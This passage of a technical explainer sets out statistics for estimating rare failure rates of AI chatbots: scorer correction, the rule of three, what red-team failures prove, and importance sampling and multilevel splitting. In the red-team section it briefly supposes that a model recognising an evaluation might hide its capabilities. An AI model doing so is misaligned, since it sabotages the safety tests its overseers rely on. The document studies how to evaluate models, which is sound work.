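The 95% interval for the improvement would then run from −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the new version might not be better.

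But both versions answered the same questions. Suppose both got 18 questions wrong, the old version alone got another 12 wrong, and the new version alone got another 2 wrong. The 18 shared failures don't show which version is better. Taking the difference in scores on each question removes them, which gives a standard error of 0.0037 and an interval from 0.3 to 1.7 points. Because only 14 questions separate the versions, an exact check is wise. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would have a probability of about 1.3%.

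In general, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{N}.$$

Miller calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free" because the same questions are usually hard for different models. In his example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. He reports that pairing lowers the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9 before dividing by N, but by his formula it falls by half, to 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. This error also affects his estimate that a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% probability. With the corrected variance, it needs about 727.

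In the paired simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only Bayesian intervals remained reliable with small samples. Arawjo later found that the Bonett-Price interval, an older and much faster non-Bayesian formula, had better worst-case coverage than their paired Bayesian method and controlled false positives better. Separately, when an evaluator picks the best of many models on one test set, the chosen model's score is biased upwards.

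### Sampling several outputs per prompt

When outputs are random, the evaluator can also run each prompt K times and average the scores. Since the elicitation probability varies between prompts, the variance of the estimate has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}\left[p_{\text{elicit}}(x)\right] + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_{\text{elicit}}(x)\,(1 - p_{\text{elicit}}(x))\right]}{K}\right).$$

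More outputs per prompt shrink only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, the elicitation probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6 when K = 1. Two outputs per prompt cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of outputs per prompt can cut it by more than two thirds. Treating all NK outputs as independent draws would hide this limit, because outputs from the same prompt share an elicitation probability.

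If new questions are cheap, they are the better use of a fixed number of runs. For M = NK runs in total, the variance is

$$\frac{K\,\mathrm{Var}[p_{\text{elicit}}(x)] + \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{elicit}}(x)(1 - p_{\text{elicit}}(x))]}{M},$$

which is smallest at K = 1. Repetition pays when questions are scarce, and especially in paired comparisons, where much of the variation between questions has already cancelled. Wang works this out for HumanEval's 164 problems and a model with 50% accuracy. Two models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect it at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated outputs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

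One output per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of p but little information about individual prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran about 225 safety prompts on GPT-4o and three smaller models. With three outputs per prompt at temperature zero, 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then collected 100 outputs per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Some prompts that had looked safe failed intermittently, and models sometimes refused a request in one run and complied in the next. For most prompts, the estimated failure rates settled only after 20 to 50 outputs.

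Three outputs miss many failures because a prompt with an elicitation probability of 10% produces three clean replies 73% of the time. It produces fifty clean replies only 0.5% of the time. Broadwater saw intermittent failures even at temperature zero, where the model should always give the same reply. In practice, small rounding differences between runs can change which token has the highest probability.

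In a preliminary experiment with one small model, Gemma 3N, Broadwater measured failure rates of 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. He calls these differences statistically stable because there were many outputs. But he reports no confidence intervals, and a hundred outputs from one prompt do not show how often the model would fail on other prompts.

Broadwater also concludes that tests with few outputs per prompt systematically underestimate risk. This is wrong for the average failure rate, because the expected estimate is the same with one output per prompt as with a hundred. The share of prompts that fail at least once does rise with the number of outputs. That share matters if users can retry until the model complies, while the average matters if each user asks once.

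### Correcting for a scorer's mistakes

Every interval above assumes that the scores are right. Automatic scorers, often language models themselves, miss some failures and flag some acceptable replies. A scorer's sensitivity s is the share of true failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of acceptable replies it flags. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, with s = 90% and f = 2%. Among 10,000 replies, the scorer flags 90 of the 100 failures and 198 of the 9,900 acceptable replies. The observed failure rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate.

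In general, the observed rate q is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p,$$

and solving for p gives the correction:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\hat{q} - \hat{f}}{\hat{s} - \hat{f}}.$$

With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true rate. The formula comes from medical statistics, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to correct for imperfect screening tests.

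In practice, the evaluator has to estimate s and f from replies that people have also labelled, and errors in f distort the estimated failure rate most when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the same scorer flags 2.088% of replies. If the evaluator then takes f to be 1.9% instead of 2%, the estimated failure rate is 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the evaluator takes f to be 2.1%, the estimate is negative. At a true rate of 30%, the same errors in f would move the estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

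Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. Rewritten for failure rates, their variance formula is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right],$$

where people have labelled m₀ acceptable replies and m₁ failures. Suppose the airline scores 100,000 replies automatically and has human labels for 500 acceptable replies and 50 failures. For a true rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.71 points, and nearly all of it comes from the uncertainty in f. The 95% interval would run from zero to about 2.4%.

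The correction works well when failures are common. Lee and colleagues simulated a scorer that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. Over 10,000 repetitions, the ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where the scorer's two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time.

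For rare failures, it may be better to ignore the automatic scorer and count the failures among the human labels. Lee and colleagues show that the correction helps most when the failure rate is near 50% and stops helping as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. Suppose the airline has unlimited scores from its automatic scorer and human labels on randomly chosen replies. Under their formula, the correction then has a smaller variance than counting human labels only if the failure rate is above about 3%. At 1% its variance is about 2.6 times as large, and at 0.1% about 25 times. The scorers they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, were all too inaccurate for the correction to beat human labels alone.

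Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate at which the scorer would flag replies, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty in s, f and the count. If the airline's limit is 5%, the corresponding flag rate is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 6.4%. With 10,000 automatic scores and the human labels above, the chatbot passes only if the scorer flags fewer than about 5.3% of replies. The paper reports a large gap between this test and an ideal one with known error rates, so a good chatbot may fail because the airline has too few human labels.

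### Combining human and automatic labels

A few human labels give an unbiased but imprecise estimate, while many automatic ones give a precise but biased estimate. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) has an example in which a model's true accuracy is 73.3%, but the automatic rater's average settles at 70% and its narrow range of uncertainty all but excludes the truth. Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to estimate the automatic scorer's average mistake and subtracts it:

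$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Z}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Z_j - \hat{Z}_j\right).$$

Here Ẑ is the automatic score and Z is the human score, which is available for only n replies. Suppose the scorer flags 2.9% of 10,000 replies. People then label 500 random replies and find 5 failures (1.0%), while the scorer had flagged 14 of the same 500 (2.8%). The corrected estimate is 2.9 − (2.8 − 1.0) = 1.1%. The evaluator does not need to estimate s and f separately.

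This basic version can be less precise than the human labels alone if the scorer is poor. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the automatic scores by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that a useless scorer has almost no influence. According to Arawjo, the human labels are then worth about

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between human and automatic scores. He considers the method worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4, which in his simulations made the labels worth about 1.5 times their number, and considers a scorer with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use.

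Rare failures weaken this method too. The airline's scorer has ρ² ≈ 0.27 at a true failure rate of 1%, so 500 human labels among 10,000 replies give an estimate about as precise as 680 human labels would alone. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, ρ² drops to 0.04 and the gain almost vanishes, because false alarms far outnumber true failures. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) obtains narrower intervals by dividing the inputs into groups and choosing how many human labels to collect in each.

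The choice between the two corrections also depends on where the human labels come from. Prediction-powered inference requires labels on a random sample of the replies under test, or on replies where the scorer's average mistake is the same. If the airline reuses labels from an earlier chatbot that failed more often, the scorer's average mistake will differ, biasing the estimate. Lee and colleagues show that the correction based on s and f remains valid then, as long as the scorer still flags the same share of failures and the same share of acceptable replies. A new chatbot whose false refund rules are harder to spot would break that condition too.

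## What a test with no failures shows

Suppose the airline asks its chatbot 3,000 random customer questions and the scorer, which we assume for now makes no mistakes, finds no false refund rules in the answers. The Monte Carlo estimate of the failure probability is then zero, and so is its estimated standard error. The simplest 95% interval would therefore run from 0% to 0%, even though 3,000 questions can't prove that the chatbot never fails.

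### The rule of three

If each reply fails independently with probability p, the chance that n replies contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises. Setting it to 5% and solving gives the largest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It approximates the upper end of a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval with no failures.

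The upper limit on the failure probability is 0.001 for 3,000 clean replies. At that rate, a chatbot answering a million questions a day would give out about 1,000 false refund rules daily. The tested chatbot could also have a far lower failure probability and produce the same test result.

| True failure probability | Chance of 3,000 clean replies | Failures per day at a million questions |
|---|---|---|
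| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |

To bring the upper limit down to ten failures a day, the airline would need 300,000 clean replies.

A first failure changes the interval for the failure rate less than one might expect. *First time seeing a rare event*, a short statistical note, gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.1/N to 4.7/N when the first failure occurs on the Nth trial. If the airline's chatbot failed for the first time on question 3,000, the upper limit would rise from about 0.10% to 0.16%, and the lower limit would rise above zero.

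When a test records no failures, the scorer has raised no false alarms, but it may have missed real failures. If it catches only half of the false refund rules, the upper limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the certification company DNV, recommends reporting an upper limit and the assumptions behind it instead of stating that a sample contained no failures.

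### Choosing between two failure rates

An upper limit does not say how much a clean test should change anyone's mind. Kaur addresses this by comparing two candidate harm rates, a riskier rate p_u and a safer rate p_s = r·p_u. In most of the paper's examples r is 0.5, so the safer model fails half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the riskier rate divided by its probability under the safer one:

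$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

Multiplying the prior odds on the riskier rate by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 adversarial prompts. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 has a likelihood ratio Λ₀ of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the riskier one a 44% probability.

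The formula also gives the number of clean trials needed to multiply the odds by some chosen factor τ or less:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u\,(1-r)}.$$

At a riskier rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds and 458 divide them by ten. Kaur also gives a figure of 299 prompts at this rate, from the condition behind the rule of three. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of producing no failures in 299 prompts. The probability that a model with a clean record is unsafe also depends on the prior odds, so it is not the same as that 5%.

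The choice of τ should reflect how much worse one mistake is than the other. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, release makes sense only when the odds on the riskier rate are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, this means τ = 0.01, which requires 915 clean prompts when the riskier rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 trials and r = 0.5, a clean result can halve the odds only if the riskier rate is above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence. The paper does not claim that any particular harm is this rare, because there are almost no reliable measurements of the rates.

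### What public benchmarks are large enough to show

Kaur applied these calculations to eight public test suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough for a result with no failures to count against a harm rate of 1%. None has the 2,995 needed for a rate of 0.1%, and the largest has 2,100. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass AdvBench with no failures 59% of the time.

Comparing two models takes more data. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The eight suites would detect that drop between 15% and 59% of the time.

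This audit covers only sample sizes. The harm rates are assumptions, and two of the suites do not measure harmful outputs. XSTest counts refusals of harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Many benchmark prompts are also variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, they would give about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

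Published results can leave even the number of trials unclear. In the model card for Claude 2, which Kaur cites, Anthropic reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot use the card to calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

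### When a clean test outweighs one failure

With 520 prompts and a riskier rate of 1%, Kaur finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is surprising at first, since one failure proves that the model can fail. But both candidate rates allow failures, and the question is only which rate fits the result better. For exactly one failure the likelihood ratio is

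$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts into factors by which the odds change. The safer rate is always half the riskier one.

| Riskier rate | Average failures at the riskier and safer rates | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 and 2.6 | 13.7 to 1 for the safer rate | 6.8 to 1 for the safer rate |
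| 0.5% | 2.6 and 1.3 | 3.7 to 1 for the safer rate | 1.8 to 1 for the safer rate |
| 0.1% | 0.52 and 0.26 | 1.3 to 1 for the safer rate | 1.5 to 1 for the riskier rate |
| 0.01% | 0.052 and 0.026 | 1.03 to 1 for the safer rate | 1.95 to 1 for the riskier rate |

When the riskier rate is 1%, we would expect more than one failure under either rate, so a single failure favours the safer rate, and no failures favours it more strongly. When the riskier rate is 0.01%, a test with no failures is likely under both rates, so it barely changes the odds. A failure would be surprising under both, but nearly twice as probable under the riskier rate.

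For 520 prompts, a test with no failures favours the safer rate as strongly as a single failure favours the riskier rate when the riskier rate is about 0.13%. When the riskier rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%, a single failure still favours it, but less strongly than a clean test favours the safer rate. Above 0.27%, both results favour the safer rate, including at 1%, where Kaur makes the comparison.

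None of this applies if the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, such as working instructions for a weapon. One reproduced failure practically proves that it can, but if the output is rare, a test with no failures is very little evidence that it can't.

### Why a red team's failure to break a model may mean little

Red teams try to provoke failures instead of drawing prompts from a fixed list. Kaur extends the calculation to them by replacing the two harm rates with two success rates. Let q₁ be the chance that the red team's procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptably safe one. If the procedure fails to elicit harm, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

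$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed attempt divides the odds by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for candidate rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if both success rates are 0.9, the factor is 1 and the attempt provides no evidence. If a red team can get nearly any model to produce something the scorer flags, its successes do not distinguish unsafe models from safe ones, and its occasional failures are due to chance. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, even five failed attempts divide the odds by only 7.6. The attack success rates that red teams usually publish do not compare safe and unsafe models, so readers cannot tell from them how much evidence a failed attempt provides.

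A tester who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has made only one attempt. An independent repetition has to start from scratch, with a different tester or random seed.

To estimate q₁, evaluators can run the procedure on a model that they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that is known to be acceptably safe. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and hides what it can do, the q₁ measured on the reference model will be too high. The success rates in Kaur's examples are all made up to illustrate how informative a discriminating red team would be. They are not evidence that any existing team succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones.

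### How much depends on the two rates chosen

Kaur's boundary of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ depends on the ratio between the two failure rates being compared. If the safer model never failed, a clean run of 100,000 trials could halve the odds of any riskier rate above 0.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the safer model failed 90% as often as the riskier one, the boundary would be 7 × 10⁻⁵. Real evaluators face a range of possible rates, and by the rule of three, 100,000 clean trials still put an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on the failure rate. A clean result therefore doesn't show which of two very low rates below Kaur's boundary is correct, but it still rules out higher ones.

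The budget of 100,000 is also an assumption. It may be realistic when experts write the prompts and read the replies, but Wu and Hilton ran billions of inputs through their small models with an automatic scorer. A stricter scorer can also make a test feasible within the budget. If it also counts borderline replies, counted events become more common and fewer trials are needed. The test then measures the rate of borderline replies, and evaluators have to show how that relates to the rate of serious ones.

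### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Kaur doesn't claim the mathematics is new, and safety engineers made much the same argument about aircraft decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that must have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still mean an average wait of 114 years for the first failure.

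Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure probability had fallen to 0.08% per input by the sixth bug. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Testing is feasible if a system seldom receives inputs and testers can run them much faster. For software that gets one input a day and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years, but flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second.

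Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Suppose that an observer initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees software run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another t hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

Software that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without one. To give the software an even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours, an observer must already have seen it run for 10⁹ hours without a failure. The same starting assumption gives a 95% upper limit of 3/t₀ on the failure rate, which is the rule of three again.

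Regulators have responded in different ways to the difficulty of verifying very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for civil aircraft software set no numerical failure rate, because no available method could verify one. Under British nuclear guidelines, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them to add separate safeguards. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while accepting that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

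For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles would show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Demonstrating a rate no higher than that with 95% confidence takes

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.95)}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Showing a rate of injuries no higher than the human one takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

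A single death raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But the 275 million figure does not use that approximation, and about 100 deaths would be expected over 11 billion miles, enough for the approximation to work well. The objection is stronger for large improvements. If the cars were 50% safer, Kalra and Paddock's simplest formula would require about 500 million miles, over which fewer than three deaths would be expected.

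Waymo has now driven about the distance in the simplest calculation. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to a French news report, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is still too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, but more common crashes can be analysed with fewer. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes a study by an insurers' research institute, which found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, based on about 50 million driverless miles.

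Even when a rate is precise, people can still dispute what it is compared with. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works.

### What prior evidence can add

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) notes that Kalra and Paddock cite neither of the 1993 papers. Ladkin expects a Bayesian version of Kalra and Paddock's calculation to give similar results, and it would unless the evaluator has strong evidence from before the test.

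Such evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the airline wants an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on its chatbot's failure probability, which normally takes 30,000 clean replies. If what it already knows about the chatbot is equivalent to 27,000 clean replies, it needs only 3,000 more. An earlier version's clean record might count as such evidence, but only if the update could not have made the chatbot worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and they see no way to become confident in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards.

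In one example, an observer sees software run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has an even chance of surviving a million hours. That conclusion depends heavily on what the observer believed before the test. In the mildest case considered, the observer already gave the software a 46% chance, so the test raised the estimate by only four percentage points.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore ask what could justify a strong prior, and find that each source of evidence has limits. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, far below what aircraft software needs, and the calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply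 to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. Running several independently written versions in parallel helps only to a limited extent, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Combining all this evidence makes a stronger case, but they think it still falls far short of establishing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, which shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and the scoring correct. Littlewood and Strigini also suggest that good development practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that its failure rate is below some small number.

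A clean test can be more persuasive to an observer who already thinks the program might never fail. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the program never fails and that it fails once in 1,000 runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the probability that it never fails rises to 95%. If the alternative is one failure in a million runs, that probability stays at about 50%. A short, fixed program could plausibly never fail, but this is very unlikely for a chatbot that samples its replies, because it can produce almost any text.

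## Directing samples toward rare failures

An evaluator who draws inputs in their natural proportions needs about three million replies without a failure to show that the failure probability is below one in a million. Nearly all of those inputs are ones the model handles well. An evaluator who has some idea which inputs cause failures can test them far more often, then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

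### Importance sampling

Instead of drawing inputs from the stated distribution D, importance sampling draws them from a different distribution Q, called the proposal. If C(x) is the 0-or-1 score of the model's output on x, multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$p = \sum_x D(x)\,C(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,C(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[w(x)\,C(x)\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

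The evaluator therefore draws N inputs from Q and averages w(x)C(x). If Q makes an input a thousand times as likely as D does, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The identity requires Q to give nonzero probability to every failing input that D can produce. For continuous inputs, densities and an integral replace the probabilities and the sum.

For the linear predictor f, an output above 25 has the same probability as a standard normal variable Z above 5, which is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Take as proposal a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but centred on 5, so that half of the draws are failures. The weight is the ratio of the two densities:

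$$w(z) = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{e^{-(z-5)^2/2}} = e^{12.5 - 5z}.$$

A failure at z = 5 counts for 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and one at z = 6 for only 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The number of draws needed depends on how much the weighted scores vary. Writing φ for the standard normal density and completing the square, their mean square is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[w^2 C\right] = \int_5^\infty e^{12.5-5z}\,\varphi(z)\,dz = e^{25}\,[1-\Phi(10)] \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-13}.$$

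This is 6.68 times p², so the variance of one weighted score is 5.68 p². Averaging N of them gives a relative standard error of √(5.68/N), which is 10% at about 570 draws. Plain sampling needs about 350 million draws for the same precision.

In principle, the best choice of Q is D restricted to the failing inputs. Every draw would then have a weight of exactly p, so one draw would be enough to find p. But calculating that weight requires knowing p already, so evaluators look for a proposal that comes close.

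Importance sampling over inputs needs nothing from the model except its outputs, but the evaluator has to know D(x) and Q(x), or at least their ratio. Nobody has a formula for the probability of an airline customer's message. The airline can instead treat a large file of past messages as the input distribution and sample from it with known probabilities. Suppose 1% of the messages concern bereavement fares. The airline tests 500 of those and 500 of the others, so each bereavement message has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the chatbot gives a false refund rule on 25 of the bereavement messages and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.02/1000 = 0.05%. A plain sample of 1,000 would have contained about ten bereavement messages and probably no failures.

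### When the proposal misses a failure region

The airline's estimate has a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points, but this reflects only the failures that the test found. The test found no failures in 500 replies to the other messages. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.6% among those messages, about twelve times the estimate for all messages.

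In the normal example, suppose the model also fails when Z is below −4, which has a probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The true failure probability is then 3.20 × 10⁻⁵. A draw from the proposal centred on 5 falls below −4 with probability 10⁻¹⁹, so 570 draws will still give an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a relative standard error of 10%. This estimate is too low by a factor of 110, and the sample contains no evidence of the error.

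The estimator is still unbiased. A draw near −4 would have a weight of about 10¹⁴, and over enough repetitions such draws would raise the average to the right value, but no evaluator will ever see one. A modest plain sample from the original distribution is a useful check. In 100,000 draws, the chance of at least one failure is 96%, and a single failure would show that the first estimate is probably far too low.

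The weights can also vary too much when inputs have many dimensions. If the dimensions are independent, the weight is a product of one factor per dimension. When each factor has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.01, a thousand of them give the weight a mean square of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000. A few draws with huge weights then dominate the average. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used multilevel splitting instead of importance sampling for neural networks because importance sampling scales poorly with the number of dimensions.

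### Multilevel splitting

Splitting breaks a rare event into a sequence of events, each fairly common given the one before. Kahn and Harris described the basic method in 1951, and Webb and colleagues adapted a later version, adaptive multilevel splitting, to neural networks. The method requires a score s(x) that measures how close the model came to failing on input x, with failure at zero or above. For an image classifier, the score can be the network's highest output for any wrong label minus its output for the right one.

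1. Draw N inputs from the stated distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of the inputs reach, such as the top tenth.
3. Discard the inputs below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random. Reject any change that takes the score below the level, and accept the others with a probability chosen so that the inputs keep following the original distribution, restricted to scores above the level. Repeat this until the copies have spread out.
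5. Set a higher level from the new scores and go on until the level reaches zero.

Step 4 uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to sample from a distribution by small random moves. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, and L₀ = −∞, the failure probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\left(s(x) \ge L_k \mid s(x) \ge L_{k-1}\right).$$

Each factor is large enough to estimate by counting. Suppose we want the probability that Z is above 5. If we keep the top tenth of the samples at each level, the first six levels are at about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Of the values above 4.75, 28.7% are above 5, so the probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.287 = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

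If the inputs at each level were independent, the relative variance would be roughly the sum of (1 − P_k)/(N P_k) over the levels, where P_k is the k-th factor. This is 56.5/N, so a relative error of 10% requires about 5,700 inputs per level, or 40,000 over seven levels. The random moves multiply the number of model runs, since the model has to run again after each one. Splitting therefore takes many more runs than 570 well-aimed draws, but far fewer than 350 million plain ones. The evaluator also does not need to know beforehand where the failures are, because splitting uses the scores to move the samples toward them.

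That advantage depends on near misses scoring higher than other inputs. If a chatbot gives a false refund rule only when a message contains one particular booking code, messages with almost the right code score no higher than any others, so the levels don't guide the samples toward the failure. Splitting can also miss a narrow failure region if all the inputs near it score poorly at an early level.

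When failures are impossible, the levels keep rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the procedure once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero. They point out that the final estimate would have been below the minimum anyway, but the real probability can be higher if the samples missed a region of failures. Any failing input that splitting finds proves that the property is false. Webb and colleagues report that the method gave the same answers as formal verification on benchmark problems and worked on larger networks.

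The method doesn't need access to the model's parameters or gradients, but it needs more information about each sample than whether the model passed or failed. For a classifier, the label probabilities are enough.

### The first comparison on language models

Wu and Hilton brought the problem to transformer language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions in which each token is independent of the others, including hexadecimal strings, tokens from Python code and random English words. For each distribution and model, they chose up to 256 target tokens that the model outputs with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each method about 65,000 model runs to estimate each probability, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

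Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the model's score for the target. It then samples the helpful tokens more often. Because it treats positions separately, it can miss inputs whose tokens raise the score only in combination, for example when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens are the same.

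Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations. It takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, and spends more time on inputs where the target's score is high. Both methods need access to the model's parameters to compute gradients.

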